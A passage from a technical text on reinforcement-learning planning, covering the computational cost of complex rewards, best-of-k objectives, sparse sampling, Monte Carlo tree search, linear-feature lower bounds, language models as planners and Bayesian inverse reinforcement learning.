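A single short term in the reward function can also produce a complicated value function. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives an example in which the state is a string of $n$ bits, and each action picks two positions and flips the bits there. Picking the same position twice changes nothing. The agent earns 1 at each step when all the bits are 0. It can get from 0110 to 0000 in one action, but it can never reach 0000 from 0111, because flipping two bits never changes whether the number of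 1s is odd or even. The value of a state is therefore positive exactly when its number of 1s is even. Circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute the reward and the transitions, but not this property, which is called parity.

Parity is hard only for certain representations. With 40 bits, a decision tree for the value function has 2⁴⁰ leaves, because every bit matters on every branch. A decision diagram merges identical branches, so it needs at most 820 nodes that test a bit to represent the count of 1s. Planning is easy here because the agent just flips the 1s in pairs.

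In *SPUDD* (2013), Hoey, St-Aubin and colleagues present a planner they built in 1999. It runs value iteration on decision diagrams, so one calculation covers every state with the same value, and it solved problems with up to 63 million states exactly. The planner also needs the reward as a diagram. In a small factory example, that diagram tests whether two parts are connected and whether they are painted. The agent earns 10 if both are true, 5 if the parts are only connected, and 0 otherwise.

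Simplifying the reward cannot help if the difficulty lies in the transitions. In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, Allender, Arora and colleagues construct factored MDPs whose reward depends on a single bit. The state describes a verifier, a program that asks random questions and then accepts or rejects. The agent supplies the answers and earns a reward if the verifier accepts. Games like this exist for every problem in PSPACE, so compact policies that played them well would give small circuits for all those problems. Complexity theorists widely believe that no such circuits exist. If they are right, the result also rules out compact policies that guarantee even a modest fraction of the optimum, whereas Liberatore's theorem covered only exactly optimal policies.

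### Rewards from a neural network

When the reward function is a neural network that scores states, the planner has no short diagram or sum of small terms to work with. This hardly matters in a flat problem, because at a millisecond per call the planner can fill the table of 40,000 rewards in 40 seconds and never need the network again. But with 40 yes-or-no variables, a billion calls cover less than 0.1% of the states. Even if every call returns 0, a planner that relies on calls alone can't rule out a reward of 1 in one of the remaining states.

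The worst case remains even if the planner can read the network's weights. Suppose the agent sets 40 switches one after another, with no chance events, and then receives the network's output for the final setting as its reward. A network's units can act as AND, OR and NOT gates, so a network can compute any logical formula. Deciding whether some setting gives a reward of 1 is then the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Liberatore covers this case by allowing any circuit to define the reward. Trained networks may be much more regular than worst-case formulas, but a planner cannot assume this without evidence about the particular network. Planners that evaluate rewards only along simulated trajectories avoid searching all states, but they may never visit the ones that matter.

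### Objectives that are not sums

Some goals concern a whole trajectory, such as "visit the mailroom and then the office, without entering the laboratory in between". Temporal logic can express such a goal, and a reward machine can track it. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that changes state and gives rewards when certain events happen. This goal takes four machine states: mailroom not yet visited, mailroom visited, finished and failed. Pairing them with the office robot's 400 states gives 1,600 states, which ordinary planning methods can handle. A reward machine does not reduce the memory that a goal requires. For the 20 items that each give a reward only once, it needs 2²⁰ states.

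Other objectives reward variety. An objective is submodular if adding an item never increases its value by more when the agent already has more items. For example, two viewpoints that each show 10 squares, 4 of them shared, show 16 together, so the second adds only 6. Sites that give a reward only on the first visit are the simplest example, so the Hamiltonian-path argument shows that exact planning for submodular objectives is NP-hard.

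Concave functions of the occupancy measure also express diminishing returns, but maximising them takes much less computation. The flow constraints are linear, and standard convex optimisation can maximise a tractable concave function under linear constraints to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. An agent can therefore plan to spread its time evenly over the states of a flat MDP, although it may have to randomise. The worst-case return over a list of reward functions is also concave in the occupancy measure.

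This works only if the objective concerns average behaviour. An objective that applies to each run separately can require memory. Suppose an agent acts twice and wants to go left once and right once. If it tosses a coin each time, it goes left once on average but succeeds in only half of its runs. If it remembers its first move and then goes the other way, it always succeeds. Both policies have the same expected number of left and right moves, so any function of the occupancy gives them the same score.

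### The best of several attempts

People who use a language model to write code or prove theorems often generate several answers and keep the best. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, study planning for this objective. An agent makes $K$ attempts of $H$ steps each in a flat MDP that it knows, always from the same starting state. Every step pays between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the expected return of its best attempt:

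$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \le K} \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_{h,i}, a_{h,i})\Big]$$

The best policy may depend on how earlier attempts went. Suppose an agent has two attempts, and on each it can choose a safe action that returns 1/2 with probability 0.9 or a risky action that returns 1 with probability 1/4. (The paper leaves the 0.9 as a parameter.) The best plan that fixes both actions in advance uses each action once, and its expected best return is 0.5875. The agent can do better by starting with the safe action, then choosing the risky action if the first attempt succeeds and the safe action again if it fails. This raises the expected best return to 0.9 × 0.625 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.6075. In some problems with many attempts, adapting to earlier results improves the expected best return by a factor of about 1.24.

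Instead of its full history, the agent needs only the current state, the step, the attempt number, the best return so far and the running total of the current attempt. Poiani and colleagues show that leaving out either of the last two can make the policy worse. This is state augmentation again, but these two quantities can take exponentially many values. If the reward at step $h$ is either 0 or $2^{-h}$, there are $2^H$ possible totals.

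Exact planning is NP-hard even with two attempts. The proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target $L$. In the corresponding planning problem, the agent has already earned $L + 1$ in its first attempt. In the second, it chooses between a fixed payment of $1 + \eta$, where $\eta$ is tiny, and a coin flip that pays 0 or 2. Chance then adds a total $X$, which includes each number on the list with probability 1/2. With probability 1/2 it also includes a bonus of $L + 3$, which gives the second attempt a chance of winning whatever the list contains. (The paper divides all payments by a constant to keep them between 0 and 1.)

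Only the amount by which the second attempt exceeds $L + 1$ matters:

- If $X$ is below $L$, neither choice beats the first attempt.
- If $X$ is above $L$, the fixed payment is better by $\eta$ on average.
- If $X$ equals $L$, the fixed payment gains only $\eta$, while the coin flip gains 1 half the time.

For a small enough $\eta$, the coin flip is therefore better exactly when some subset adds up to $L$. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8. If $L = 11$, the subset 3 and 8 adds up to $L$. $X$ then equals 11 with probability 1/16, and at $\eta = 1/64$ the agent should flip the coin. If $L = 12$, no subset adds up to $L$, so the fixed payment is better.

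However, the right choice has only a tiny advantage, which can shrink in proportion to $2^{-n}$ with $n$ numbers on the list. The problem can therefore still have a fully polynomial approximation scheme, an algorithm that guarantees a loss of at most $\epsilon$ in time polynomial in the size of the problem and $1/\epsilon$. Poiani and colleagues give one that rounds every reward to a grid with spacing $\kappa$, so that the running total and the best return each take at most about $H/\kappa$ values. It then plans exactly for the rounded rewards, working backwards from the last step of the last attempt.

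Rounding changes the return of any attempt, and therefore the best return, by at most $\kappa H$. It can lower the computed return of the optimal policy and raise that of the chosen policy, so the total loss is at most $2\kappa H$. The algorithm takes on the order of $K|S|^2|A|H^3/\kappa^2$ operations. For 100 states, 4 actions and two attempts of ten steps, $\kappa = 0.025$ guarantees a loss of at most 0.5 out of a possible 10. That takes about 7 × 10¹⁰ operations, or 70 seconds at a billion per second, and halving the permitted loss quadruples the time.

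No such scheme exists for items that give a reward only once, unless P equals NP. Returns in the Hamiltonian-path problem are whole numbers, so a plan within 1/2 of the optimum would show whether a return of $n$ is possible. Exact planning in the best-of-$K$ problem is hard because the totals can have many digits, which rounding removes. With once-only items, the agent has to remember which ones it has already visited, even if the rewards are rounded.

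### A checklist for cheaper rewards

A slightly different reward might make exact planning possible, which is worth checking before settling for an approximate planner. The state counts in the table are for the grid with 20 items.

| Rewrite | What it saves | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for the items only in a fixed order | 105 million states become 2,100 | Credit for items reached early; the chosen order may be a poor one |
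| Pay on every visit | 105 million states become 100 | The point of collecting: the robot may return to one item forever |
| Ignore the ten least valuable items | 105 million states become 102,400 | Up to the total value of those items |
| Track the time since an event, not the last $k$ steps | Up to $2^k$ records become $k + 1$ values | Differences between histories with the same most recent event |
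| Round the rewards | Fewer distinct totals and smaller diagrams | Small differences that add up over many steps |
| Replace a neural network with a sum of small terms | Structure that a planner can use | Effects that appear only when several features combine |
| Replace the best of $K$ attempts with expected return | Memory of earlier attempts | The advantage of taking risks once a good result is secure |

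Some of these losses have simple bounds. If rounding changes no reward by more than $\kappa$, it changes no discounted return by more than $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, and the plan loses at most twice that. For $\kappa = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the loss is at most 0.4. The same formula applies to a substitute for a neural network, with $\kappa$ as the largest error over all states and actions, which testing a sample of states cannot establish. The planner tends to choose plans that reach states the substitute overrates, so the error along the plan can be much larger than the average error in the sample. A sensible check is to run the finished plan in simulation and score the states it visits with the original network.

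If an agent has several candidate rewards, the modeller also needs to check that a rewrite preserves the differences between them. In Alice's gridworld, a modeller could save states by merging dirt and lava into a single category, "not grass". The candidate with a heavy lava penalty and the candidate without one would then each have to assign lava and dirt the same reward, and the planner would have no reason to avoid the lava.

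## Choosing an approximate planner

If no rewrite of the reward makes exact planning feasible, the planner has to be approximate. Most approximate planners use a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. This suits large factored models, since sampling from them takes little computation. The planners differ in how they allocate their simulator calls, and each works well only on problems with the right structure.

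### Sparse sampling

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, describe a planner that never computes a whole policy. It takes the current state, chooses one action, and plans again from wherever that action leads. To estimate the value of an action, it draws $C$ next states from the simulator, estimates the value of each one by the same method, and averages:

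$$\hat q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{\gamma}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \max_{a'} \hat q_{h-1}(s_i, a')$$

Here $s_1, \dots, s_C$ are the sampled next states, $h$ is the number of steps left to look ahead, and $\hat q_0 = 0$. The formula is a Bellman backup with a sample average in place of the sum over all next states.

Because the backup uses only that average, the amount of computation does not depend on the number of states. If values lie between 0 and 20, the average of $C$ independent draws has a standard error of at most $10/\sqrt{C}$, whether the action can lead to a hundred states or a trillion. A small sample gives a poor picture of which states are likely, but it can still estimate their average value well.

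The horizon is a much bigger problem. With $k$ actions, every estimate requires $kC$ further estimates one level down, so looking $H$ steps ahead takes about $(kC)^H$ simulator calls. With 4 actions, 10 samples per action and the 90-step horizon that suits $\gamma = 0.95$, one decision takes 40⁹⁰ (about 10¹⁴⁴) calls. Looking only five steps ahead takes 102 million calls, but those steps carry 23% of the total discounted weight.

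Kearns and colleagues prove that their planner can come as close to the optimal return as the user likes, but the proof requires far more than ten samples. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 out of a possible 20, their formulas require a depth of 203 and about 10¹³ samples per action.

A better analysis might reduce these numbers, but no planner that relies only on a simulator can avoid exponential growth in the horizon. The proof uses a binary tree with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. Nothing on the way down indicates where the reward is, so a planner has to try a large share of the leaves, and a tree of depth 90 has 1.2 × 10²⁷ leaves.

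Some problems allow shortcuts:

- The planner can draw fewer samples deeper in the tree, where discounting makes errors matter less. One such scheme reduces the running time to its square root, though the square root of 10¹⁴⁴ is still 10⁷².
- It can merge nodes at the same depth that represent the same state. If only 10,000 states are reachable, a tree of depth 90 has at most 900,000 nodes, and 10 samples for each of 4 actions take 36 million calls.
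- It can start from a rough estimate of the value function at the leaves instead of zero. Looking $H$ steps ahead multiplies any error in that estimate by $\gamma^H$, so a good estimate can replace much of the depth.

Sampling every state and action directly handles long horizons better than sparse sampling does, but large state spaces worse. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the number of simulator calls grows as $|S||A|/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted loss. Ignoring constant factors, a loss of 1 at $\gamma = 0.95$ with 4 actions takes about 3 × 10⁸ calls for 10,000 states, and 3.5 × 10¹⁶ for states described by 40 yes-or-no variables. Sparse sampling is therefore worth considering only if there are too many states to sample and a few steps of lookahead are enough.

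The planner samples every action at every node, so its tree does not depend on the reward function. This helps an agent that is unsure of its reward. With 100 candidate rewards, for example, the agent can draw the tree once and then back up values through it separately for each candidate.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling calls the simulator as often for unpromising actions as for promising ones, while Monte Carlo tree search concentrates on actions that have done well so far. It simulates trajectories one at a time from the current state and keeps a growing tree of the states it has visited. The planner uses a formula to choose actions inside the tree. When a trajectory leaves the tree, the planner adds a node, finishes the trajectory with a simple rule, such as random moves, and updates the average return of every node along the path.

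The best-known version, UCT, chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\bar X_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{m_i}}$$

where $\bar X_i$ is the average return after action $i$, $m_i$ is the number of times the planner has tried it, and $m$ is the number of visits to the current node. The second term is a bonus for actions that the planner has rarely tried. Suppose a node has had 100 visits:

| Action | Visits | Average return | Bonus | Score |
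|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| B | 30 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| C | 10 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 1.26 |

UCT chooses C, which has the worst average, because ten visits are weak evidence. If C's average stays at 0.3, UCT tries it seven times in a row and then switches to B.

The bonus for a neglected action keeps growing, so UCT eventually tries every action and settles on the best branch. Coquelin and Munos, in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2014), confirm that its regret, the total return it loses compared with always following the best branch, eventually grows only logarithmically with the number of trajectories. But they also show that UCT may take impossibly long to reach this rate. The bonus formula comes from statistics for independent draws from a fixed distribution, whereas the returns at a node change as the planner changes its choices further down the tree.

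The example is a chain of decisions. With ten steps, leaving at the first step gives a reward of 0.9, leaving at the second gives 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the last. Staying to the end gives 1. Until the planner reaches the end, each deeper trajectory makes staying look worse, so the planner continues only because of the exploration bonus. That bonus grows with the logarithm of the visits to the node above, so each extra visit deep in the chain can require exponentially more visits higher up.

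In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) corrected an oversight in the original proof for rewards between 0 and 1. By their formula, UCT needs at least 8 × 10¹³ trajectories to find the best path in a chain of 16 steps. An exhaustive search would be far faster, because a binary tree of that depth has only 65,536 leaves. For 20 steps, the minimum number of trajectories has more than 100 trillion digits.

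These results concern the worst case, and *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) points out that they do not explain why UCT succeeds in Go with the limited number of trajectories it can run during a game. One plausible reason is that a strong move in Go usually does fairly well even when mediocre moves follow it, so early averages already favor it. UCT is a poor choice when success requires one exact sequence of actions and near misses earn nothing. It can also overlook rare disasters. If a disaster happens in one trajectory out of 1,000, a sample of 500 trajectories has a 61% chance of containing none.

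### AlphaZero's learned policy and value

Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ states, and a game can last hundreds of moves. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, searches a tree of moves using a neural network with two outputs. The value output estimates the result of the game from a given position, so the search can stop after a few moves. The policy output gives a probability for each move, so the search can concentrate on a few of them. AlphaZero trains the network on games against itself to predict which moves the search will select and who will win, and the improved network makes later searches stronger.

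The selection formula replaces UCT's bonus with one that depends on the policy's probability $P_i$ for each action:

$$Q_i + c\,P_i\,\frac{\sqrt{m}}{m_i + 1}$$

$Q_i$ is the average value found after action $i$, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c = 2$ and the network gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 to actions A, B and C in the table above. Their scores are then 0.67, 0.95 and 0.48, so the search chooses B rather than C.

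This saves a lot of work if the network's outputs are accurate, but it makes the search depend on them. Suppose the network gives the best action a probability of 0.001, untried actions start with a value of 0, and the leading alternative scores about 0.6. The search then needs about 90,000 trajectories before it first tries the best action. If the probability is exactly 0, it may never try it. Errors in the network's value output are also a problem. Lookahead multiplies the error at a leaf by $\gamma^H$, but nobody knows how large that error is for positions unlike those in training.

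Even a network with no preference between actions doesn't restore a useful guarantee. Orseau and Munos apply AlphaZero's formula to the chain of decisions, with equal probabilities for the two actions and averages of true returns in place of the network's values. For 20 steps and $c = 4$, their formula gives a minimum of 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, trajectories. (The paper prints 2²⁰⁴⁸, which matches the formula only with natural logarithms in place of base-2 ones. The UCT figures above also come from the formulas and not from the paper's printed examples.)

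MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, also learns the model it searches, which removes the need for a simulator but adds another source of error. If a learned model has a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, only about 40% of its 90-step trajectories will contain no serious mistakes. A search may also favour mistakes that inflate returns, just as it favours states that a substitute reward overrates.

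Training takes more computation when the agent has several candidate rewards. A value network trained for one reward function can't be relied on to predict returns under another, so the agent has to train a separate network for each candidate or train one network that takes the reward function as an input. AssistanceZero adapts this kind of search to an assistant that does not yet know its user's goal.

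### Values that are linear in known features

AlphaZero's network is too complicated for current theory to say when planning with it will succeed. Theorists have learned more about a simpler approximation, in which the value of an action is a weighted sum of known features:

$$q^*(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(s,a)$$

Here $q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. For an office robot, the features might include the distance to the mailroom and the number of people waiting for coffee. If the planner knew the $d$ weights, it could act optimally in every state by choosing the action with the highest weighted sum of features. Ordinary regression can find $d$ weights from a modest number of measurements, so one might expect the number of simulator calls to grow only polynomially in $d$ and the horizon $H$.

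Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that this hope is false. Even if the formula holds exactly and the planner knows all the features, every planner that guarantees a near-optimal policy needs, on some problems, a number of calls that is exponential in either $d$ or $H$, whichever gives the smaller number. Discounted problems can require a number of calls exponential in $d$.

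The proof constructs an MDP in which one good action is hidden among a huge number of others. Each action has a feature vector, and any two vectors are nearly at right angles, which is possible because a $d$-dimensional space can hold exponentially many such vectors. The same action is good in every state, and taking it ends the episode with a reward. Any other action leads one step deeper and gives no reward, except at the last step, where it gives a reward of 1 with a tiny probability. Repeating an action ends the episode with no reward.

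The weights point along the good action's vector, so that action has the highest value. The features grow by a factor of at least 1.5 with each step back from the end. This makes the good action better by at least 1/4 at the first step, even though the differences at the last step are almost undetectable. The planner can identify the good action only by trying it or by collecting enough of the rare rewards at the end.

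With 2,561 features and 50 steps, the paper's formulas give 485 million actions, and a wrong action at the last step gives a reward of 1 at most once in about 1.9 billion tries on average. Any planner that finds the good first action at least 72% of the time, whichever action it is, needs 34 million calls on average in the worst case. Doubling both the number of features and the number of steps increases this to about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ calls.

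Few real problems have hundreds of millions of actions, but planning can be hard with far fewer. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) shows that the lower bound is still exponential, in a root of $d$ or $H$, when the number of actions is only the smaller of $d^{1/4}$ and $H^{1/2}$. If the number of actions $A$ is fixed and the optimal state values are linear in the features, the paper's planner, TensorPlan, needs a number of calls polynomial in $(dH/\delta)^A$, where $\delta$ is the permitted loss. But even with 100 features, 50 steps, 4 actions and a permitted loss of 1, $(dH/\delta)^A$ is about 6 × 10¹⁴.

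### Few queries, but too much computation

Planning can be computationally intractable even when it requires few simulator calls. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) studies problems with three actions, deterministic transitions, random rewards, and optimal state and action values that are linear in the features. Polynomially many calls are enough to solve these problems, but the computation takes time exponential in roughly the fourth root of the feature dimension $d$ or the horizon $H$, whichever is smaller. This result depends on the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that even randomized algorithms need exponential time to solve satisfiability.

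In the construction, the state contains a truth assignment for a logical formula, and the actions flip variables. The planner does well if it reaches a satisfying assignment quickly. If it stops anywhere else, its chance of a reward is so small that it learns almost nothing from the rewards about where the satisfying assignment is. A planner that did well would therefore have solved the formula. The construction needs noisy rewards, because if rewards were deterministic too, an algorithm could solve such problems in time proportional to $dH$.

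OpenAI's claimed algorithm would refute both the Exponential Time Hypothesis and its randomized version. If reviewers confirm the claim, this exponential bound will no longer be justified, because it assumes the randomized version. An earlier, weaker result that Kane and colleagues build on would still hold. It rules out polynomial-time algorithms unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm.

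### When efficient planning returns

Planning becomes tractable again if the features can represent the values of every policy, not only the optimal one. This condition is much stronger, because it includes policies no sensible agent would follow. *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) gives planners that need polynomially many simulator calls and polynomial computation under this condition. They work even if the simulator can return only to states it has already visited, as when a program reloads a saved game.

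*Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in $q^\pi$-realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and colleagues, 2022) improves on these planners with a more cautious form of policy iteration. It switches to a new action only if that action still looks better after allowing for the largest likely error in both actions' estimated values. This prevents many harmful changes, so the bound on the loss grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of its square.

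Suppose there are 50 features and 4 actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.95$, so the maximum possible value is 20. If the features represent every policy's values exactly, limiting the loss to about 1 takes on the order of 1.6 × 10¹¹ calls and 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, ignoring constants and logarithms. These counts are large, but they don't depend on the number of states.

Imperfect features limit how good the plan can be. The bound multiplies the features' largest error by about $\sqrt{d}/(1-\gamma)$, or 141 in this example, so features that are wrong by at most 0.01 can add about 1.4 to the loss. Guaranteeing a much smaller loss can take exponentially many calls, so if the bound is too loose, improving the features is more promising than adding computation.

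Requiring linear values for only some policies does not make planning tractable. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) considers policies that score actions with a second set of known features and take the highest-scoring one. Even if all these policies have linear values, finding a policy within 0.05 of the best of them is NP-hard. For softmax policies, which choose higher-scoring actions with higher probability, planning takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of $d$, under the same randomized hypothesis.

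The condition on all policies also suits an agent that averages its candidate rewards. Return is linear in reward, so features that represent every policy's values under each candidate also represent them under the mean reward. Optimal values are not linear in reward, because the best policy can differ between candidates. Features that represent the optimal values for each candidate may therefore not represent them for the mean.

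### Local search

Policy gradient methods start with a policy that has adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, and estimate from simulated runs how a small change in each parameter would affect the expected return. They then change all the parameters slightly in the direction that increases the return, and repeat. Each update takes little computation. An update that uses 10,000 runs of 90 steps takes 900,000 simulator calls, and doubling the horizon only doubles this number.

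These methods find a policy that no small change improves, which may be far from the best one. Suppose an agent in a corridor can leave at the first step for a reward of 0.5, or walk forward for ten steps to earn 1. If it turns back after the first step, it gets nothing. With a policy that walks forward with probability $p$ at every step, the expected return is

$$J(p) = 0.5(1-p) + p^{10}$$

At $p = 0.5$, the slope of this function is about −0.48, so the method reduces $p$ until the agent always leaves immediately and earns 0.5. It finds the better policy only if it starts with $p$ above 0.72. Starting from demonstrations by someone who knows the way can solve this problem. Policy gradient methods for cautious objectives have the same weakness because they also improve the policy in small steps.

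Trajectory optimisation adjusts a single sequence of actions rather than a policy. Engineers often use it for smooth physical movements, and have the robot replan every few steps using new observations. It has trouble with obstacles, because small changes may not be able to move a path from the left of a lava pool to the right without crossing the lava. A fixed sequence also can't respond to chance events. If a coin flip decides which of two doors is open, the best sequence succeeds half the time, while a policy that looks first always succeeds.

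A planner can also limit its search to a chosen class of policies. Kearns and colleagues report that if the class is simple enough, a planner can find a policy close to the best in the class in time that does not depend on the number of states. But *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) constructs classes of up to $2^H$ policies for which finding a policy within 1/4 of the optimum takes a number of simulator calls proportional to the size of the class. This is no better than testing the policies one by one. Asking an expert for help doesn't reduce the number of calls if the expert's policy is outside the class.

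A related bound applies to alignment training, which uses a reward to improve a model's answers. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that, under the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm restricted to linear softmax policies can always succeed with both polynomial data and polynomial time.

### Language models as planners

Several studies up to 2024 found that language models failed at simple planning tasks, but the best models no longer do. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, such as delivering packages and stacking blocks. Each task was written in PDDL, a formal language for specifying the objects, actions, starting state and goal. The largest block-stacking tasks had 477 blocks, and some tasks required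 plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

The comparison included three classical planners, which are search programs built for such tasks. Each had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In a second version of the tasks, the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, which does not affect a classical planner.

| Planner | Type | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
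|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | Classical | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Classical | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of the tasks, but its lead over the classical planners depends on the mix of domains. It solved all 45 tasks in one domain where the best classical planner solved 38, but only 16 in a planetary rover domain where LAMA solved 34. Using the best of the three classical planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than any single planner or model did.

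Familiarity with the domains explains only part of the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names. In the four it never recognised, it solved 134 tasks with random names and 141 with normal names.

These tasks are easier than planning in an MDP because actions have no random effects and any plan that reaches the goal counts as a success, however long it is. Classical planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan. They also run on a single processor core, often for only seconds, whereas the language models need clusters of specialised chips.

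A language model can also translate a task into PDDL and leave the search to a classical planner. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested this on four sets of tasks from PlanBench, an older benchmark. Translating the tasks increased GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 77% to 92% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 75% to 90%. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded about 97% of the time with or without the translation. With the translation, GPT-5.4 solved every task in three of the sets and more than 90% in the fourth. The main risk is a mistake in the translation, because the classical planner will then find a valid plan for the wrong problem.

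Success rates are much lower when the goal and constraints are not written in a formal language. In *LiveGeo* (2026), models plan activities over several days, choosing places that must all fit together. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash each got 8.7% of itineraries entirely right, Grok 4.5 got 6.0%, and the other six models got at most 2.0%. The models often chose suitable individual places, but one incompatible choice can make the whole itinerary wrong. If a plan has 20 choices and each is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan is right only 12% of the time.

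*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) examined more than 3,100 attempts by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 at tasks in four domains. As tasks got longer, planning and memory errors came to account for most failures. For example, the models divided a task badly into subtasks or forgot an earlier instruction. A language model classified the failures, and its classifications closely matched those of human reviewers.

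None of these tests measured expected return or required a model to weigh several reward functions against each other. The results support using a language model to propose plans if something else evaluates them. An agent unsure of its reward could evaluate each proposed plan by simulating it and computing its return under every candidate reward.

### Matching the planner to the problem

| Problem | Planner to try first | Typical failure |
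|---|---|---|
| The states fit in memory | Exact value or policy iteration | Too many sweeps when the discount factor is close to 1 |
| Too many states, but only a few steps matter | Sparse sampling | Ignores rewards beyond its horizon |
| Long horizon, and early results are a good guide | Monte Carlo tree search | Misses a narrow path whose early results look bad |
| Many similar decisions, with time to train beforehand | AlphaZero-style search | Overlooks actions that the network wrongly dismisses |
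| Known features fit the values of every policy | Cautious approximate policy iteration | Magnifies errors in the features |
| A good starting policy is available | Policy gradients | Stops at a policy that no small change improves |
| Smooth movement with little randomness | Trajectory optimisation with frequent replanning | Stays on the wrong side of an obstacle |
| Formal goal, no randomness, any valid plan will do | Classical planner, or a language model with a plan checker | Finds a plan much longer than necessary |
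| Task described in ordinary language | Language model that translates for a classical planner | Solves the wrong problem after a faulty translation |

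## Inferring which reward functions are plausible

A cautious agent needs a planner even before it chooses a policy, because working out which reward functions are plausible involves planning. A demonstrated action is evidence about the reward only because a competent agent would take that action under some reward functions and not others. To tell these reward functions apart, the agent has to work out what the demonstrator would do under each one.

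### One planning problem for every proposal

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with a prior probability for each reward function $r$. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the demonstrated actions if $r$ were the demonstrator's reward. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the reward posterior. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the method in 2007 with a likelihood that researchers still use, called the Boltzmann likelihood:

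$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, q^*_r(s,a)\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(\beta\, q^*_r(s,b)\big)}$$

Here $q^*_r$ is the optimal action value $q^*$ from the previous section for reward function $r$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. When $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always choose the best action. The likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of the likelihoods of its actions.

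Suppose a demonstrator faces the three routes from the earlier example and takes Route B, which crosses ground Y. Treating the choice of route as a single action with $\beta = 1$ gives

| | H1: X is harmful | H2: Y is harmful | H3: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Probability of choosing Route B | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.500 |
| Posterior | 0.22 | 0.001 | 0.78 |

The choice nearly rules out H2, under which Route B is the worst route. It also more than doubles the probability of H1, because a demonstrator who thought neither kind of ground harmful would have taken Route A half the time. The result depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the demonstrator often picks poor routes, so the same choice leaves H1 with a probability of 0.14 and H2 with 0.13.

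The most likely action under this formula is always the optimal one. A program that computed the exact likelihood of every action would also find the optimal policy, so exact likelihoods are at least as hard to compute as exact plans.

With only three hypotheses, the agent can compute the posterior directly. If the reward can be any number in every state, it has to draw samples from the posterior instead, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The loop is:

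1. Start with some reward function and compute its optimal values.
2. Propose a slightly different reward function.
3. Solve the MDP for the proposal to get its optimal values.
4. Compute prior times likelihood for the proposal, and divide by the same product for the current reward function. Move to the proposal if the ratio is above 1, and otherwise move with probability equal to the ratio.
5. Record the current reward function and return to step 2.

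In the long run, the loop visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. The ratio in step 4 cancels the posterior's normalising constant, so there is no need to compute it by summing over all possible reward functions.

Step 3 takes nearly all the time. If solving one MDP takes a second, 10,000 proposals take just under 3 hours. At ten minutes each, they take 69 days. Value iteration took 36 seconds to solve the flat problem with 10,000 states, so 10,000 proposals for it would take about four days. For problems that need deep reinforcement learning, one solution can take hours, and Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call repeating that computation thousands of times completely untenable.

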